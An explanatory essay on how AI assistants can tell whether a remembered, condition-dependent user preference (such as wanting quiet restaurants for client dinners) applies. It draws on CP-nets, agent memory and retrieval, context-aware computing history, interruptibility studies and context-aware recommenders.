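# Whether AI assistants can infer the context that makes a user's preference apply

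## When a preference applies only in some situations

Many AI assistants keep notes on their users from one session to the next, so that a person doesn't have to repeat that she is vegetarian or likes short answers. These notes work well for preferences that apply in every situation. But people's choices also depend on who is with them, what the occasion is and how much they can spend, so an assistant can easily apply a remembered preference in a situation where it doesn't fit.

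Suppose a user tells her assistant that she likes quiet restaurants when she hosts clients. Weeks later she writes, "Book dinner with J. Ortiz." She doesn't say whether Ortiz is a client. If so, the assistant should look for a quiet place, but if Ortiz is an old friend, her stated preference doesn't apply and she may well want somewhere lively. To choose the right restaurant, the assistant needs to know the preference and its condition, and it needs some way to find out whether that condition holds for this dinner.

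Preferences that depend on the situation are common enough that hospitality researchers study them. In *Customer restaurant choice*, Chua, Ab Karim and colleagues (2020) examined how important various factors are to customers choosing a restaurant, by dining occasion and type of restaurant.

### Validity, applicability and scope

The user's liking for quiet restaurants is a conditional preference because she holds it only under a certain condition, which is that she is hosting clients. In *CUPID*, a test of how well language models pick up such preferences, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who wants help with a paper. The researcher wants the text to stress classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, but embraces computational methods when working with Dr. Park, who argued for them. Kim and colleagues assume that a single factor,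 such as a person, a place or a tool, determines what the user wants in each session. Real conditions are often more complicated. Even "hosting clients" requires both that Ortiz be a client and that the user be the host.

A preference is valid if the user still holds it, and it applies if it should guide the answer in the present situation. Suppose a user's note says that she wants quiet restaurants for client dinners. If she says next year that noise no longer bothers her or her clients, the preference is no longer valid for any future dinner. But suppose she asks the assistant to book a dinner with Ortiz, who is an old friend. The preference is still valid, because she will want a quiet room for her next client. It is also on topic, because the note and the request both concern restaurants. Yet it does not apply to this dinner, and an assistant that checks only for topic and validity will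 book a quiet room anyway.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this distinction. Each item has two versions with the same remembered preference and the same wording of the request, but the situation changes so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. One item concerns a coffee drinker who accepts only single-origin beans brewed by hand. At a counter in a market, this user asks what to order. The preference should decide the answer if the user's wristband has enough credit for that coffee, but not if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. The situations vary in companions, occasion, time, beneficiary, role, resources, physical state and emotional state. The user in the restaurant case stated her condition, but few people who describe their taste in coffee would think to add "unless I cannot afford it", so an assistant may have to infer that condition.

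The scope of a preference is the set of situations in which it ought to guide the assistant. A memory note, the short text that an assistant writes about the user and reads in later sessions, has a scope as well, and the two can differ. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, distinguish three sets:

- sc(*H*), the situations in which the original interaction, *H*, warrants the behaviour. For the restaurant user these are dinners at which she hosts clients.
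- sc(*m*), the situations that the note, *m*, covers as written. If the note reads "prefers quiet restaurants", this set has grown to include every dinner.
- sc<sub>π</sub>(*m*), the situations in which the assistant, π, in fact acts on the note. Even a note that keeps the words "when hosting clients" may lead an assistant to treat quiet as her general taste and to act on it with friends.

The assistant can therefore lose a condition when it writes the note or when it uses it. Liang and colleagues isolate the loss during writing with a minimal example, which also applies to the restaurant. The full note is the pair (quiet, hosting clients), and the shortened note is (quiet, ·), which records the preference correctly but omits the condition. Suppose that a quiet restaurant is right for client dinners and wrong for all others, and that the assistant follows each note exactly. With the full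 note, it makes no mistakes. With the shortened note, its error rate equals the probability that a dinner is not a client dinner, so a user who hosts clients at three dinners in ten gets the wrong restaurant for the other seven.

Some designs record a preference's scope and validity separately. In *HabitusMem* (2026), by Lu, Guo and colleagues, each memory has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. If the scope of an oat-milk order is "this delivery only", the memory keeps the exact quantity but does not affect later orders. The status field marks a claim as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. Status is slightly broader than validity because a user can withdraw permission to use a preference she still holds.

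### Writing a conditional preference down

The simplest formal statement is

if *c*, then *a* ≻ *b*

where *c* is the condition, *a* and *b* are options, and ≻ means "is preferable to, for this user". In the example, *c* is hosting clients, *a* a quiet restaurant and *b* a lively one. The comparison holds *ceteris paribus*, all else being equal: she prefers the quiet restaurant to a lively one with the same food, price and location. The statement does not say whether she would pay twice as much for the quiet. It is also silent about dinners at which *c* is false. With friends she may prefer lively places, or not care, or never have told the assistant anything.

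In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) turned such statements into a formal model called the conditional preference network, or CP-net. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the user's ranking of the second variable's values depends on the value of the first, called its parent. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. The paper's opening example uses soup and wine as the variables. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup with either wine, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three preferences are enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white.

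The restaurant case also needs two variables, company and noise level, with an arrow from company to noise. If the user has said that she likes lively places with friends, the table for noise has these rows:

| Company | Ranking of noise level |
|---|---|
| Client | quiet ≻ lively |
| Friend | lively ≻ quiet |

Finding the best option is easy once the company is known. The procedure fixes the values the situation determines, then follows the arrows from parents to children, giving each remaining variable its best value given its parents. It returns quiet when "client" is fixed and lively when "friend" is fixed. The time this takes grows linearly with the number of variables.

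Company is unlike soup, because the user does not choose whether Ortiz is a client. It is tempting to record that she is indifferent between the two kinds of company, but Boutilier and colleagues show that indifference of this sort makes a network contradict itself. Under the all-else-equal reading, indifference would make a lively dinner with a client exactly as good as a lively dinner with a friend, and likewise for quiet dinners. Then, with ~ for "as good as",

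client and quiet ≻ client and lively ~ friend and lively ≻ friend and quiet ~ client and quiet

and the first dinner would be better than itself. The remedy is to leave the kinds of company unranked, or to treat company as a given fact, which is how an assistant meets it anyway.

The model also allows a row of the table to be empty. If the user has spoken only about clients, the "friend" row has no ranking, so neither quiet nor lively ranks above the other for a dinner with a friend. This reflects her original remark accurately, because the preference gives no guidance when its condition isn't met, and the assistant must choose on other grounds.

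A CP-net does not supply either of the two facts missing from the Ortiz request. The person whose preferences it describes supplies the arrows by naming the variables that affect each choice, and the value of "company" also comes from outside the CP-net. An assistant has to infer the arrow from what the user has said and done, and the value of "company" from whatever it can find out about Ortiz.

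### How a language-model agent remembers and acts

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions such as a calendar lookup, a search or a booking. It usually has a memory of earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents simply as language models that use tools in a loop.

The model can take into account only what is in its input: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls. The input has a maximum length, and it does not carry over from one session to the next. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) therefore gets a folder of files that it reads and writes through its tools, and the files stay as it left them between sessions.

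The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes agent memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. Managing includes merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting old entries. Ordinary text is the most common storage format, according to *AI Meets Brain* (2025), so a note about the restaurant user may be only one sentence, and the format doesn't require the agent to include the condition. Other systems have a specific place for the condition. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a small language model reads the last few turns of a conversation and extracts condition-action pairs, close to "if *c*, then *a*".

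A long-standing user may have hundreds of notes, too many to put into every input, so a retrieval step picks out a few. Usually an embedding model, a separate program, turns each note and the current request into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system then scores each note by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between its vector **u** and the request's vector **v**:

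cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One of the memory systems in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) finds the five notes closest to the request and adds them to the model's input. The model then decides which tools to call.

For "Book dinner with J. Ortiz", the note about quiet restaurants will probably score well because both texts concern eating out. The score does not measure whether Ortiz is a client. Another note might contain that information, but the search may miss it if it refers to Ortiz only as "the new buyer at the Lisbon firm". Du notes more generally that the most similar record is not always the most useful: a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, even if its wording barely resembles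 the question.

How the agent divides a conversation into notes matters too. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who says in one conversation that she likes concise code and that the current project must run on Python 3.9. Her liking for concise code may guide later projects, while the Python requirement concerns only this one, but a system that stores both as a single memory will retrieve them together.

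Once the notes are in the input, the developer's instructions influence how the model treats them. One set of instructions in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) directs the model to apply the user's rules and preferences unprompted, even when the request does not suggest them. This is reasonable because users rarely repeat their preferences with each request. But the instructions encourage the model to use a note and do not mention checking whether the note's condition is met.

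To call a tool, the model writes a function's name and the details the function needs, for example a contacts search for "Ortiz". The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. It can make more calls before it either calls the booking function or replies to the user. In the example, the model can therefore use tools both to find out who Ortiz is and to commit the user to a reservation.

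### Two meanings of "context"

Engineers who build agents use "context" to mean the text that the model receives. Anthropic defines it as the set of tokens, the small units into which a model divides text. "Input" is a clearer name for that, and it leaves "context" for its everyday meaning, the circumstances that affect what a request means or which answer suits it. Ortiz's relationship to the user, the purpose of the dinner and the budget are all context in this sense. Researchers disagree about whether such circumstances can be described in advance or whether people settle them as they interact.

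The input can omit relevant circumstances and include irrelevant information. Ortiz may be a client even if the input doesn't include that fact. The input may also contain the quiet-restaurant note, her calendar and a month of conversation, most of it irrelevant to this dinner. A longer input can hold more evidence about the situation, but someone or something still has to supply that evidence, and the agent still has to work out what it means for the booking.

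### Five steps from a remark to a booking

For the agent to use the restaurant preference correctly, it has to get through five steps.

1. Learn the condition. From what the user says and does, the agent must work out that quiet matters to her when she hosts clients, and not, for instance, on weekdays or in expensive restaurants. Her explicit remark makes this easy. A record of past bookings would leave several explanations open.
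2. Store it. The note has to keep "when hosting clients" through every later summary and merger, and retrieval has to bring it back with those words intact.
3. Observe the present. The agent needs evidence about Ortiz and the dinner, which may lie in the request, in other notes, or in a calendar or contact list that it can search.
4. Judge the fit. Evidence seldom arrives in the words of the condition. A contact entry that gives Ortiz's employer, or a calendar entry headed "Ortiz birthday", still leaves the agent to decide whether this counts as hosting a client.
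5. Ask when unsure. A short question, "Is this a client dinner?", can replace a good deal of guesswork. It also costs the user some attention, and Boutilier and colleagues warned that too many unnecessary questions annoy people and make a system less usable.

Success at one step does not make up for failure at another. If the note has been shortened to "prefers quiet restaurants", learning from a contacts search that Ortiz is an old friend gives the agent no reason to ignore the preference, because the note no longer limits it to meals with clients. If the note is complete but the agent never looks Ortiz up, it books without knowing whether the preference applies. Asking the user can fix either problem, but only if the agent notices that something is missing, and a note without its condition looks complete.

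## How sensor-based systems represented a user's situation

Engineers worked on the third and fourth steps, observing the user's current situation and judging what it means, long before language models existed. From around 1990 they built software that detected where people were, who was near them and what they were doing, and changed its behaviour to match. They called this context-aware computing. The software usually had no conversation to interpret, so its designers had to decide in advance which facts about a situation it would record and what each combination of facts would mean.

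### Badges and palm-sized computers

At Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, Mark Weiser proposed ubiquitous computing, in which everyday surroundings would contain many small, specialised computers, more than there were people using them. Desktop software did not need to account for its surroundings because they hardly changed. But people would carry a portable device from a meeting to lunch and then home, and what suited them in one place might not suit them in the next.

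*The Active Badge Location System* (Want, Hopper and colleagues, 1992) describes one of the first working systems, which came from Olivetti Research in England. Office staff wore badges that reported their location to a central service through a network of sensors. According to the Cambridge University Computer Laboratory, the first version transmitted a five-bit code every fifteen seconds. The Laboratory later had more than 200 badges and 300 sensors in daily use. The system's original purpose was to route telephone calls. A receptionist looked up a person's latest location in a table and forwarded the call to the nearest extension. The table did not show whether it was a good time to call.

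*An Overview of the ParcTab Ubiquitous Computing Experiment*, by Want, Schilit and colleagues, describes PARC's own test system, a palm-sized computer connected to the office network. *Context-Aware Computing Applications* (Schilit, Adams and Want, 1994), from the same period, sorts the uses of context into four kinds. Proximate selection makes nearby things easier to choose, for instance by offering the closest printers. Automatic contextual reconfiguration connects and disconnects components as the surroundings change. Contextual information and commands give different results in different places, so "print" can mean the printer in the user's room. Context-triggered actions run automatically when a stated condition becomes true, so they have the same form as a conditional preference (if *c*, then do *a*).

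### What the early definitions counted as context

Schilit and Theimer, whose 1994 paper introduced the term "context-aware", defined context as a person's location, the identities of nearby people and objects, and changes to those objects. Brown, Bovey and Chen added the time of day, the season and the temperature in 1997, and Anind Dey added the user's emotional state and focus of attention in 1998. *Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing* also counted emotional state as context, but noted that most systems so far had used only location.

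Some researchers defined context with a synonym, as the user's "environment" or "situation", instead of a list. Dey, Abowd and Salber (2001), in *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping*, found that neither approach helped designers much. A synonym doesn't identify which parts of a situation matter, and designers can't use a list to decide whether something missing from it counts as context. The paper's example is the user's own preferences and interests, which none of the lists covers.

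Their replacement defined context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of entities". An entity is any person, place or object that matters when someone uses an application, and the user and the application count as entities too. The information counts as context whether a sensor supplies it or the user types it in.

For the Ortiz dinner, the assistant needs to know whether Ortiz is a client, and the definitions differ on whether that fact is context. Schilit and Theimer's definition includes Ortiz's identity once Ortiz is nearby, but not Ortiz's business with the user. Schilit, Adams and Want came closer, because they included the user's social situation, such as being with one's manager rather than a co-worker. The 2001 definition covers the fact, since it helps to characterise the situation of someone relevant to the booking. But this definition also covers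 nearly everything else about Ortiz, and the designer must still work out which facts are relevant. Dey and colleagues acknowledged that it makes almost any application context-aware to some degree.

To make the definition usable, they named four basic categories of context: identity, location, status and time. Identity means a unique identifier, such as a badge number. Status means a characteristic of the entity that software can sense or query, such as the noise level of a room or whether a person is talking. Apart from spatial relations such as being in the same room, the categories describe one entity at a time. "Client" fits them poorly because it is a relationship between Ortiz and the user, or between their employers.

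Rodis (2018), in *On defining and modeling context-awareness*, raised a different objection, that an influential 1999 definition excluded systems without users. The definition described a context-aware system as one that gives users information or services relevant to their task, but software that operates a dam's floodgates responds to rainfall and water level with no user involved. Rodis therefore defined context mathematically, as a set of variables that a system accepts as input and turns into output, each with a record of its values at successive moments. For the restaurant user, one variable might be company, with the record "client, friend, friend, client".

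Rodis's definition is an especially clear example of the representational view, which treats context as information that designers can define in advance, encode and store. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) found the same view in the definitions by Schilit, Dey and others. He objected to its assumptions that context is information, that designers can specify in advance what it includes, that the same features stay relevant from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity.

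### From sensor readings to "in a meeting"

Salber, Dey and Abowd (1999) put the representational view into practice with the Context Toolkit, which they modelled on the toolkits that programmers use for buttons and menus. A programmer can add a button to a screen without knowing whether the user will press it with a mouse or a pen. The Context Toolkit aimed to let programmers use a person's location just as easily, without knowing what hardware detected it.

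Suppose an application has to act whenever a meeting starts. Between the sensors and the action, the information passes through several components:

1. A sensor detects a badge. The reading contains little more than the badge's number and the place.
2. A widget, the component that stands between a sensor and the rest of the software, adds the time and stores the reading. An interpreter, which turns one kind of information into another, replaces the badge number with a name.
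3. An aggregator collects the information about one entity. For a room, this might include who is present and how loud it is.
4. Another interpreter combines these facts. If the room holds several people and the sound level is high, it returns "meeting".
5. The application receives this result and calls a service, a component that carries out an action such as delivering a message or turning on a light.

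The application receives the result by subscribing to the component that produces it. It finds the component through a registry called the discoverer, then names the procedure that the application will run when a new reading arrives. It can also add filters, for example to receive only readings about certain people between 9 and 11 a.m. The component compares each new reading with every subscriber's filters and sends it to the subscribers whose filters match. Each of those applications then runs the procedure it named, so a rule fires without anyone giving a command.

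Separating the sensors from their uses worked well as engineering. Dey and colleagues ran a display at the entrance to their laboratory for more than two years that showed who was in the building. At first people announced themselves by touching a small electronic button to a reader. When the team switched to radio tags that antennas detected automatically, they did not have to change any of the display's code. Another group added the toolkit to an electronic whiteboard so that it began recording when people gathered around it and captured what they said before anyone wrote. The change took about 25 lines of code in a main program file of 892 lines.

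The weak point is the fourth step, where the system infers a social fact from measurements. A designer has chosen to treat a high sound level in an occupied room as sufficient evidence of a meeting, although it does not define one. Dey and colleagues themselves wrote that one can "guess" from these two facts that a meeting is going on. A simpler version assumed that a meeting was beginning whenever two or more people were present. Both versions would mistake a noisy lunch for a meeting and miss a video call that one person takes alone.

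The designer's later choices can be just as questionable. The same laboratory had a mailing list that delivered messages only to members who were in the building. It was meant to spare people messages that didn't interest them, and it used presence as a stand-in for interest. That is reasonable for "there is cake in the kitchen", but a member at home who is waiting for a decision about tomorrow's demonstration would miss the message, even though the software correctly detects that she is out.

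### The restaurant preference as a rule

The preference for quiet restaurants is easy to write in this style:

when the user asks for a dinner booking,
if the guest's category is "client" and the user is the host,
then set the noise level to quiet.

In this case, most of the sensor data comes from records. A calendar widget supplies the date and the guest's name, and an interpreter looks up the name in the user's contacts and returns a category. If Ortiz is listed as a "client", the rule triggers a booking service to reserve a quiet table. The rule has the same form as a row in a CP-net's table, and the toolkit supplies the value that a CP-net must get from outside. The rule will work consistently for dinners similar to those the designer had in mind.

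The rule first fails when a person's category is missing. If Ortiz's entry has only a phone number, the software treats the condition as false, so the rule doesn't fire and the booking goes ahead as if Ortiz were not a client. The designer can add a third value, "unknown", but then has to specify what should happen in that case.

A filled-in category can also mislead. If the interpreter labels people as clients when their employer is on the company's client list, Ortiz, a college friend who works for one of those firms, is labeled a client even at her own birthday dinner. A contact list could allow two categories per person, but the rule would still need a way to tell which one matters at that dinner. Whether the user is hosting is no easier to infer. Whoever sends the calendar invitation is often the host, but an assistant may send it for someone else, or the client may have suggested the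 dinner and intend to pay.

A badge or a microphone also measures only the present, but the dinner is next Thursday. When the user asks for a table, Ortiz is in another city and the restaurant is empty, so almost everything the software can learn about the occasion has to come from what people have written.

Each of these faults can be repaired, usually by adding another field or exception, but somebody has to foresee the need for it. The next user may want quiet only when her father joins her, because he wears a hearing aid, and a system whose contact categories are "client", "colleague" and "friend" cannot represent that. Dey and colleagues accepted that most context cannot be sensed automatically and that applications must rely on users to enter it, although their own work concentrated on the context that sensors can supply.

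### Measuring whether someone can be interrupted

The Active Badge did not show whether a person wanted to take a call. Several research groups later tried to infer this from sensor data, and they measured their success more thoroughly than most builders of context-aware systems did. Willingness to be interrupted is a useful test of such systems because it is a social matter and the only direct evidence of it is what the person says.

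Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the offices of four senior administrators at their university. About twice an hour, a computer asked the administrators aloud to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible), which produced 672 ratings. Before building any sensors, the researchers wanted to know which ones would be worth building, so human coders watched the five minutes before each rating and marked events that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as talking, using the phone, writing or having a guest. The researchers then trained statistical models to distinguish ratings of 5 from all the others.

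The best model was right 82.4 percent of the time. Always predicting "not a 5" would have been right 68.0 percent of the time, because the administrators gave lower ratings in about two thirds of cases. Most of the gain came from detecting whether anyone in the office was talking. A sensor for that alone would have raised accuracy to 75.9 percent. Adding the phone, keyboard, mouse and time of day raised it to 79.2 percent.

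For comparison, 40 people, mostly students, watched clips of 15 or 30 seconds and judged whether administrators they did not know could be interrupted. Their accuracy was 76.9 percent, against 70.6 percent for always answering "not a 5" on the clips they saw. Longer clips did not improve accuracy, and the observers who felt surest were no more accurate than the rest. On the full five-point scale, observers rated the administrator as more interruptible than she or he had reported in half of their judgements, and as less interruptible in only 19 percent. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people may tend to see others as available when they themselves want to interrupt.

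On the full scale, the observers matched the administrator's exact rating in 30.7 percent of cases, barely better than always answering 5, and the best model did so in 51.5 percent. The comparison shows that a few crude measurements can be as accurate as a stranger's first impression, but not that sensors are better judges than people in general. The model had learned from ratings by the same four administrators, whereas the observers were strangers who never found out whether they were right. A colleague would probably do better than either, and could also start to speak and then leave if the other person kept typing.

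The labels may also make the link between the ratings and talking or phone use look stronger than it is. In 54 cases, an administrator heard the question but didn't answer, usually because of a phone call or a guest, and the researchers counted these as ratings of 5. These cases make up a quarter of all the 5s, so talking and phone use were bound to predict some of the ratings. The link is probably real, since the researchers note that earlier studies and the answered prompts also show it.

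*Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, 2004) repeated the test with real sensors and a wider range of people. The participants were two managers, five researchers and three interns at a corporate laboratory, who gave 975 ratings. The sensor data came from microphones, motion detectors, switches on doors and phones, and a program that logged computer use. The model was 79.5 percent accurate, compared with 70.1 percent for always predicting "not a 5".

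The model's overall accuracy was nearly 80 percent, but it missed 157 of the 292 moments that workers rated 5, when they least wanted to be interrupted. A phone that used the model to decide when to stay silent would have rung in more than half of those moments. When the model did predict a 5, it was right in 135 of 178 cases.

Mouse movement also meant different things for different people. The managers were more interruptible when moving the mouse, presumably because they were not on the phone or talking to someone. The researchers were less interruptible when moving the mouse in a programming tool, because they were concentrating. Separate models for managers, researchers and interns reached accuracies of 87.7, 81.1 and 80.1 percent, each better than the single model for everyone. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*,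 studied concentration on a task because earlier models had mainly captured social activity.

For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible at Microsoft recorded three people for five hours each. The participants then watched the video and marked how disruptive an interruption would have been at different times (low, medium or high). Personal models predicted these labels from computer activity, calendar entries, conversation and whether the person was looking at the screen. The paper reports results for two of the three people. Their models were 73 and 64 percent accurate, compared with 53 and 37 percent for always choosing the most common label.

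Even these figures probably overstate how well the models would perform in use. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and tested the models on a random 15 percent of them. The first user's state changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, or about once every minute and a half, so nearly every test slice had the same label as training slices recorded within seconds of it. A model tested on a new day would not have had training slices recorded so close to the test slices.

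When Horvitz and Apacible applied each user's model to the other user, accuracy fell to 28 and 32 percent, below the score for always guessing the most common label. A model trained on all three people did better, at 55 percent for the first user and 66 percent for the second. The calendar alone did not improve accuracy for the first user and raised it from 37 to 44 percent for the second. It may have helped so little partly because people skip meetings. In a later call-handling system, Bayesphone, Horvitz and colleagues used a separate model to estimate whether the user would attend a meeting on the calendar.

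| Judge | What it had to tell apart | Accuracy | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogarty and colleagues, simulated sensors, 4 people | ratings of 5 from the rest | 82.4% | 68.0% |
| 40 observers of the same recordings | ratings of 5 from the rest | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Fogarty and colleagues, real sensors, 10 people | ratings of 5 from the rest | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Horvitz and Apacible, first user | low, medium or high cost | 73% | 53% |
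| Horvitz and Apacible, second user | low, medium or high cost | 64% | 37% |

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) collected labels during the working day. A small window occasionally appeared with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy", and the program trained a personal model on each user's answers. After several weeks, the models for four users were right between 70 and 87 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report what share of moments were busy, so we can't tell how accurate a model that always gave the same answer would have been. The users said they found the questions somewhat annoying.

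### Acting on an uncertain inference

None of these models could be certain, and the Microsoft systems did not treat their output as a fact. They estimated a probability for each possible state and weighed it by what a mistake would cost. With *E* for the evidence, *I<sub>i</sub>* for the possible states of interruptibility and *C* for the cost of interrupting in each state, the expected cost of an interruption is

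Σ<sub>i</sub> p(*I<sub>i</sub>* | *E*) · C(*I<sub>i</sub>*)

One BusyBody user set the cost of an alert at one dollar when she was busy and nothing when she was free. If the model estimates a 30 percent chance that she is busy, the expected cost of an alert is 30 cents, and the system can deliver messages worth more than that.

The restaurant rule improves if it uses the same method. Suppose the evidence gives a 30 percent chance that Ortiz is a client. The user would pay $100 to avoid taking a client to a noisy place and $20 to avoid a dull evening with a friend. A quiet restaurant has an expected cost of $14 (0.7 × $20), and a lively one has an expected cost of $30 (0.3 × $100). The assistant should book the quiet restaurant even though Ortiz is probably a friend, and should do so whenever the chance of a client is above one in six. This solves the problem of the missing category if the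 30 percent estimate is sound.

A busy administrator leaves physical traces that a sensor can detect at that moment, such as a voice or a lifted phone receiver. Dinner with a client and dinner with a friend may involve the same number of people, the same amount of talking and the same table. They differ in the history between the two people, and it is harder to see how a sensor could estimate that. The interruptibility studies are good evidence that cheap sensors can detect a social state with a physical sign, but they provide little evidence about states without one.

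### Learning preferences from recorded context

In all these systems a designer wrote the preference down or the user reported it. Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or restaurants, learn preferences from past ratings. An ordinary recommender estimates how much a user will like an item:

*R*: User × Item → Rating

This leaves no room for a conditional preference, because the user gets the same prediction for a restaurant whoever is coming to dinner. Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin, who did much to establish the study of context-aware recommender systems, proposed adding the circumstances as a third input:

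*R*: User × Item × Context → Rating

The system now needs the context recorded with every rating. Suppose the restaurant user has rated twenty meals out of five stars, ten in quiet restaurants and ten in lively ones, and has noted who she was with each time. In each group of ten, she ate three meals with clients and seven with friends.

| Company | Average for quiet restaurants | Average for lively restaurants |
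|---|---|---|
| Clients | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Friends | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| All meals | 3.6 | 3.4 |

A recommender that ignores who she eats with uses only the bottom row and suggests quiet restaurants every time. If her future dinners follow the same pattern, it will be wrong for seven out of ten. The shortened memory note, "prefers quiet restaurants", has the same result, but here the system lost the condition by averaging her dinners together rather than because someone deleted it.

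Adomavicius and Tuzhilin distinguish three stages at which a recommender can use context. The method they call contextual pre-filtering uses it before prediction. For a dinner with a friend, the system discards the ratings from client dinners and runs an ordinary recommender on the rest. It suggests a lively restaurant because that kind scores 4.0 and the other kind 3.0. The method is simple and works with any existing recommender, but it discards data, so a prediction for a client dinner uses only three ratings of each kind of restaurant.

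In contextual post-filtering, the system makes its prediction from all the ratings and corrects it afterwards. It first predicts 3.6 stars for quiet restaurants and 3.4 for lively ones. A correction might take one star off quiet restaurants when the user is going out with friends, because people seldom choose them for such evenings. Quiet restaurants drop to 2.6, so lively ones rank first. This method uses all the data for the main prediction, but the final ranking depends on whether the correction suits this user.

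Contextual modelling puts the context inside the predictive model. A simple version adds an adjustment to the average for each kind of restaurant:

predicted rating = average for this kind of restaurant + adjustment for this kind of restaurant in this company

For this user, the adjustments for quiet restaurants are +1.4 with clients and −0.6 with friends, and for lively ones −1.4 and +0.6. These adjustments reproduce the first two rows of the table exactly. The model has an advantage when a user has given few ratings, because it can estimate a typical adjustment from thousands of other users and then change it as her own ratings arrive. The typical adjustment may not suit her, however, if she differs from those users. In the interruptibility study, mouse activity had opposite meanings for managers and researchers, so a shared adjustment would have been wrong for one of the groups.

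Scarcity comes quickly, because each new variable multiplies the number of situations that the system has to tell apart. Take a very diligent user who has rated 240 meals, and suppose that they are spread evenly:

| Context recorded | Situations | Ratings in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 240 |
| Company (client, colleague, friend, family) | 4 | 60 |
| and occasion (ordinary, celebration) | 8 | 30 |
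| and budget (low, medium, high) | 24 | 10 |
| and day (weekday, weekend) | 48 | 5 |
| and meal (lunch, dinner) | 96 | 2.5 |

In the best case, the 240 meals are spread evenly across the 96 situations, and the two or three ratings in each situation must cover every restaurant in the city. If the meals fell into the situations at random, about eight situations would have no ratings. Someone who has rated 24 meals, already a lot for most people, would have no ratings for at least 72 of them.

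The designer can merge similar situations, for example by treating clients and colleagues as "work". Each prediction can then use more ratings, but merging is a mistake if the user wants quiet with clients and doesn't care about it with colleagues. The designer can also leave out variables that make no difference. For the restaurant user, company alone would be enough, with 60 ratings in each situation. But to leave out the others safely, the designer must already know that her preference depends on company and not on the day or the budget. The arrow from company to noise in her CP-net represents this dependence, which may be different for the next user.

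An unrecorded variable is a bigger problem than one with too few ratings. For example, a user might give the same quiet restaurant five stars in March and three in April. If the rating form has no field for who ate with her, neither a filter nor a larger model can tell whether she changed her mind, had a bad meal or brought a friend.

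## The argument that context is produced in interaction

A designer who learns that it matters who a user is with can add a field for it to the rating form. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that more fields would solve the problem. He proposed the interactional view, in which people settle the context of an activity together while they are doing it. If he is right, some facts a designer wants to record do not exist until the people involved have settled them.

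Dourish began with the odd fact that the founders of context-aware computing credited social scientists with the idea. Weiser cited the anthropologists Lucy Suchman and Jean Lave, and Gregory Abowd, who helped to build the Context Toolkit, named Suchman's work as a motive for his own field. They concluded that computers should respond to the settings in which people use them, and they began measuring and storing those settings. But Suchman had criticised the practice of explaining human action with formal models, and the engineers had responded by building another formal model.

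### Two traditions and four assumptions

Dourish traces the misunderstanding to two traditions in the study of society. Positivist researchers look for simplified models that hold across many occasions and do not depend on the observer, as physicists do. Phenomenological researchers hold that a social fact, such as a meeting having begun, exists only through people's ability to recognise it and act on it. Engineers inherited the positivist approach, while Suchman worked in the phenomenological tradition. Dourish considers the two incompatible. He finds four positivist assumptions in context-aware systems and replaces each one.

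| Assumption in context-aware systems | Dourish's replacement | At a dinner with Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Context is information, which software can store like any other. | Being context is a relation. A thing is or isn't relevant to a particular activity. | Ortiz's job title is context only if it matters to this dinner. |
| Designers can define in advance what counts as context. | The range of relevant features changes as the activity proceeds. | The designer listed company, date and budget, but Ortiz arrives on crutches and the stairs matter. |
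| Context is stable, so the same features matter every time. | Context belongs to one occasion and the people taking part in it. | Who pays may matter tonight and not next month. |
| Context is separate from the activity that happens within it. | People produce and maintain context through the activity. | The two make it a business dinner by talking business. |

A designer who treats context as stable can still expect a person's location to change, and the Context Toolkit existed to report such changes. The designer assumes that location is relevant every time people do the same kind of thing.

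Dourish considers the last assumption, separability, the most important. A designer who accepts it treats a conversation as the activity and the room as its context, and stores a description of each. But two people can make the room part of their conversation by remarking that someone might overhear them. The line between activity and context then depends on what they say.

### Suchman on plans

Suchman came to Xerox PARC as a doctoral student in 1979. Xerox had launched a large photocopier with advertisements promising that users only had to press a green button, but customers were complaining that it was too complicated. Her colleagues set out to design a help system that would coach the user. They based it on the theory, then common in artificial intelligence, that people act by carrying out plans and understand each other by recognising those plans.

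Suchman (1985) argued against this theory in *Plans and Situated Actions*, using recordings of people trying to operate such a machine. Some twenty years later, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* traced the users' difficulties to the unequal access that user and machine had to the situation. The machine could register only actions that changed its own state, so it could not detect that a user had frowned at an instruction or taken it in a sense its writer had not expected.

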